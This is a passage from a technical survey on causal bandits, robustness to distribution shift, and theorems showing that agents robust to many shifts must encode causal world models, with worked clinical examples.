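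MIN-UCB takes the limits as given and does not need a causal graph, but a graph can help set them separately for each arm. In the clinical trial, suppose the share of older patients is known to be within 8 percentage points of the historical 60%. The average for the low dose equals this share, so it lies between 0.52 and 0.68. The average for the high dose does not depend on age and stays at 0.5, so the low dose is still better and the learner does not need to explore. An analyst who knew only that each average had moved by at most 0.08 could not rule out 0.58 for the high dose, so the learner would have to try both.

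*Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) poses the same problem for a learner that has to identify the best arm with high probability. It argues that the ideal algorithm would decide in each round whether to use the offline data. If the data were misleading, the algorithm would need as many trials as the best method without them, up to a constant factor.

### The two goals compared

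Researchers rarely compare methods built for one goal with methods built for the other, partly because the methods start from different problems. Bellot and colleagues, for example, left causal bandit algorithms out of their experiments because those algorithms are designed for a single environment with several variables to intervene on.

The table describes typical work on each goal, and individual methods can differ.

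| | Causal bandits | Robustness to distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | The environment stays the same, and the learner knows the causal graph or can learn enough of it | Some relation to the reward, or some limit on the shift, holds in every environment |
| Data | Trials that the learner chooses itself | Logged rounds from one or more earlier environments |
| Hidden confounding | None, or between the reward and variables the learner can set | Between the reward and the observed context |
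| Performance measure | Cumulative or simple regret | Expected reward in the worst environment of a stated set |
| Guarantee | Regret depends on the causal structure instead of the full number of arms | No other policy has a higher robust value |
| Typical failure | The graph is wrong or the environment changes, and the learner keeps choosing an inferior arm | The policy ignores useful information, or relies on a relation that was stable only in training |

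## Must an agent that handles many shifts have a causal model?

Most methods for either goal start from causal assumptions that a researcher supplies. An agent might also handle shifts without being given any, for instance if it is a large neural network with experience of many environments. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that any agent with low regret after every shift in a large enough set must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, whatever its design or training.

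Earlier theory had not settled whether an agent that handles many shifts must have a causal model. Transportability theory describes what a learner needs if all its prior knowledge takes the form of a causal graph, but a neural network may rely on other regularities. Richens and Everitt point out that the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 proves much less than the idea it is famous for, that every good controller must be a model of the system it controls, and that a trivial controller can satisfy the theorem.

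Regret here means the expected reward that a policy loses in the shifted environment compared with the best policy for that environment, rather than the total loss over a learning run, as in bandit research.

Low regret after every shift is also a stricter standard than a high robust value. In the earlier example with X1 and X2, the policy that uses X2 alone earns 0.80 whatever the value of γ, the link between X1 and the hidden variable. An agent that knew γ could earn 0.98 when γ is 1 or −1, and almost 1.13 when γ is very large. The invariant policy therefore has regret of 0.18 to 0.33 in these environments, even though no policy has a higher robust value if γ can take any value. This policy does not need a causal model, but that does not contradict the theorem, because the policy's regret is not low.

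### What the theorem assumes

The environment consists of variables with finitely many values, including every common cause of two or more of them. The agent sees some of these variables or none, makes one decision, and receives a reward that depends on the decision and the variables. There are four main assumptions:

- **Shifts.** The agent must cope with all local interventions and all mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to 1 or swapping 0 and 1. A mixture applies one of several local interventions at random, with given probabilities.
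- **Information.** The agent knows which shift has occurred. This is easier than having to find out, so any knowledge it needs here it would also need in the harder case.
- **Effects of decisions.** The decision does not change any variable that affects the reward. Most prediction tasks meet this condition, but the farmer's problem does not, because her heat lamps change the temperature. In its original form, the theorem therefore excludes typical causal bandits.
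- **Relevance.** No single policy is best for every distribution of the variables. This rules out the case where pooling is enough because the agent sees every cause of the reward.

Richens and Everitt chose local interventions because one can define them without knowing the causal graph. Other shifts can require that knowledge. For example, making Y depend on X would create a loop if Y already affected X.

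The exact version of the theorem assumes that the agent is optimal after every shift. An observer who has only the agent's policies, the reward function and the list of variables can then work out the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that affects the reward. This includes variables that matter only because the agent uses them as clues.

The result holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions require exact coincidences. For example, if X changes only the variance of Y and the expected reward depends only on the average of Y, shifts in X never change the best action, so we can't learn anything about X from the agent's choices.

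Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. Someone with the causal model can compute the best policy for any of these shifts, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

### Reading a probability from a switch between actions

The proof works by locating the point at which a gradual shift makes the agent switch actions. A simplified version of an example from *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) shows how.

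Suppose an infection has two strains, 0 and 1. Drug 0 cures only strain 0, and drug 1 cures only strain 1. Half of the patients on a ward have already taken an antibiotic that works mainly against strain 0. Of the patients who haven't taken the antibiotic, 70% have strain 0, compared with 10% of those who have. All other patients have strain 1. The agent must choose one drug for the whole ward. An observer knows what each drug does but not these percentages, and sees only which drug the agent chooses.

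If nobody on the ward has taken the antibiotic, the agent chooses drug 0. This shows that more than half of the patients have strain 0, but not how many. To find the number, the observer mixes this shift with another one whose effect on the reward is already known:

1. With probability q, a patient has not taken the antibiotic.
2. With probability 1 − q, the patient has strain 1.
3. The observer raises q from 0 to 1 and notes where the agent switches from drug 1 to drug 0.

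Let p be the unknown share of patients with strain 0 when nobody has taken the antibiotic. In the mixture, drug 0 cures a share qp of patients and drug 1 cures 1 − qp. The two are equal when qp = 1/2, so

p = 1/(2q)

The agent switches at q = 5/7, which gives p = 0.7.

The same method works when everyone has taken the antibiotic. Drug 1 is then better, so the observer mixes this shift with one that gives every patient strain 0. The switch comes at q = 5/9, which means 90% of patients who have taken the antibiotic have strain 1 and 10% have strain 0. Since 10% differs from 70%, the antibiotic must affect the strain.

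For the ordinary ward, the switch comes at q = 5/6, so 40% of patients have strain 0. If z is the share of patients who have not taken the antibiotic, then 0.7z + 0.1(1 − z) = 0.4, so z = 0.5. The observer now has the complete causal model without testing anyone for either strain. In a larger graph, the proof starts with the direct causes of the reward and works upstream one variable at a time.

The agent could not make all these choices correctly if it knew only the ward's ordinary records. The records show that the antibiotic and the strain are related, but the same numbers could arise if doctors had prescribed the antibiotic mainly to patients with strain 1. The two explanations predict different shares of strain 0 after a shift:

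| | Antibiotic affects strain | Strain affects prescribing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ward | 40% | 40% |
| Nobody has taken the antibiotic | 70% | 40% |
| Everybody has taken it | 10% | 40% |

An agent that believed the second explanation would still choose drug 1 when nobody had taken the antibiotic, and would cure 30% of patients instead of 70%. Limits on causal discovery therefore also limit adaptation. If the training data fit both explanations, no training method can guarantee the right choice after such a shift without a further assumption.

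### Agents that are nearly optimal

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version. Suppose the agent may lose up to 0.1 cures per patient after any shift. In the first mixture, the two drugs differ by no more than that when q is between 0.64 and 0.79, so the agent may switch anywhere in this range. The observer would then estimate p to be between 64% and 78%. In general, the errors in the extracted model grow in proportion to the regret bound when the bound is small.

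The errors can still be large for variables further upstream. In the example, z = (s − 0.1)/0.6, where s is the share of strain 0 on the ordinary ward, so an error of 0.03 in s becomes an error of 0.05 in z. If the antibiotic changed the share of strain 0 by 6 percentage points instead of 60, the same error in s would become an error of 0.5 in z, making the estimate useless.

The observer adds an arrow to the graph only if an effect is too large to be due to the agent's mistakes. The extracted graph may therefore omit weak influences, but it contains no false arrows.

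Richens and Everitt tested the extraction method on 1,000 random environments with two actions and two hidden binary variables, X and Y. The method had to find which variable affected the other, as well as the joint probabilities. When the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected reward between the two actions before the shift, the method found the correct causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

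The agents in this experiment were simulated. For each shift, the researchers computed the best action from the true model and chose at random if both actions were within the regret bound. The result shows that the extraction still works with a fair amount of regret in very small graphs, but not that a trained agent would achieve low regret after so many shifts.

### What a few shifts require

The theorem covers a very large set of shifts. With ten two-valued variables, a local intervention can leave each variable alone, swap its values, or set it to 0 or 1. That gives 4^10, or about a million, combinations, before counting mixtures of them. The warfarin data, by comparison, came from 21 research groups. Some of the shifts may be impossible in practice, such as changing a gene in every patient.

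An agent that faces only a few shifts can manage with much less knowledge. If the only possible changes are that everyone or no one has taken the antibiotic, it only needs to choose drug 1 in the first case and drug 0 in the second. These two rules would be equally good whether the shares of strain 0 were 10% and 70% or 45% and 55%. Even if the agent also handles mixtures with q at every multiple of 0.1, its choices show only that p is between 62.5% and 71.4%.

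Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still requires some causal knowledge, though less than the full model, but they do not prove how much. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, studies a related question about agents that bet on future observations. Such an agent can always make the best bet in two different environments without its bets revealing which one it is in, because the best bet depends only on whether a probability is above or below one half.

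The probabilities become recoverable if the agent also has to compare each event with lotteries whose odds are known, which does the same job as mixing in a known shift. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

2δ + 1/(4K²)

For an optimal agent, this means a typical error of up to 0.5 with one lottery and up to 0.05 with ten. Nayebi concludes that what an agent must learn depends on the tasks used to test it.

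### What an observer can extract and what the agent represents

The theorem shows that the agent's policies contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model, but not that the agent stores the model in a recognizable form or uses it to decide. For the first mixture, the agent could follow the rule "choose drug 0 if q is above 5/7" without representing strains. The observer can work out the 70% share from 5/7 only if they know which variables exist and what each drug does.

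Richens and Everitt use the term "informationally equivalent" for this relation between policy and model. A stronger claim about what happens inside the agent would need other evidence, though their title is easy to read as making one. One study they cite, by Kenneth Li and colleagues in 2022, examined a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. This is evidence, unavailable from the predictions alone, that the network used the representation.

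### New goals and hidden states

In a follow-up, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals instead. Their agent can see the full state of the environment and pursues goals with up to n steps in sequence. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They prove that its policy determines the probability P of moving from any state to any other after a given action, with an error of at most

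√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.06 for goals of 201 steps. An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore have learned an accurate predictive model, even if it fails fairly often.

The proof again relies on a switching point. In Nayebi's version, the agent must commit in advance to one of two outcomes: a transition happens at most k times in n attempts, or it happens more often. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice shows roughly how likely the transition is.

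Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the worst-case theorem guaranteed nothing. But the average error of the extracted model still fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is better evidence about learned behavior than the 2024 experiment, although the environment was still small and artificial.

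A predictive model of this kind contains less causal information than the model in the 2024 theorem. If the state has two variables, X and Y, an agent can plan perfectly using the probabilities of their next joint values. These probabilities generally do not show whether X affects Y or Y affects X within the same step, which matters once a shift changes one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

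Both theorems also assume a deterministic policy or a bound on the worst case. Nayebi proves similar results for agents that act partly at random and have low regret only on average, including when they cannot see the full state. Such an agent's memory must distinguish two histories if they call for opposite bets and the right bet is clear in both. An agent that has to detect shifts itself would therefore need to remember signs of any shift that reverses the best action. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise studies an agent that sees only its own history, so any model of the world must be in its memory.

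### Actions that change the environment

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the 2024 theorem to agents whose actions change the variables that affect the reward, which brings the theorem closer to causal bandits. In one of the paper's examples, an agent controls a sprinkler and earns a reward if the grass is wet, minus a penalty for using the sprinkler. The agent knows the month, which affects the chance of rain.

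In the workshop version, the extraction method works only if the observer already knows which variables the action directly affects and with what probabilities. In the sprinkler example, the observer must know how likely the grass is to be wet with and without the sprinkler, in rain and in dry weather. The method can then recover how the month affects rain. A learner in a causal bandit often has to find out the effects of the arms, so the extension assumes a large part of what such a learner would need to know.

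### Why one environment requires less

A bandit learner that stays on the ordinary ward needs no causal model. Drug 0 cures 40% of patients there and drug 1 cures 60%, so a learner that tries both will eventually settle on drug 1. That choice is right whether the antibiotic affects the strain or the strain affects prescribing. Shahverdikondori and colleagues proved that, for some causal bandits, identifying the causes of the reward with very high confidence increases regret.

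After a shift, the learner can restart its trials, but it will give some patients the worse drug while it relearns. An agent with the causal model would choose the better drug from the first patient onward.

An observer could still extract the causal model by recording which drug this learner settles on after each of many shifts. But the learner would not have had the model beforehand, because it ran new trials on every ward. Richens and Everitt therefore focus on agents that adapt without retraining, the only ones whose low regret shows that they already had the causal knowledge when the shift occurred. If a learner also uses data from the new environments, the theorem implies that its old and new data together must contain enough information to determine the causal model.
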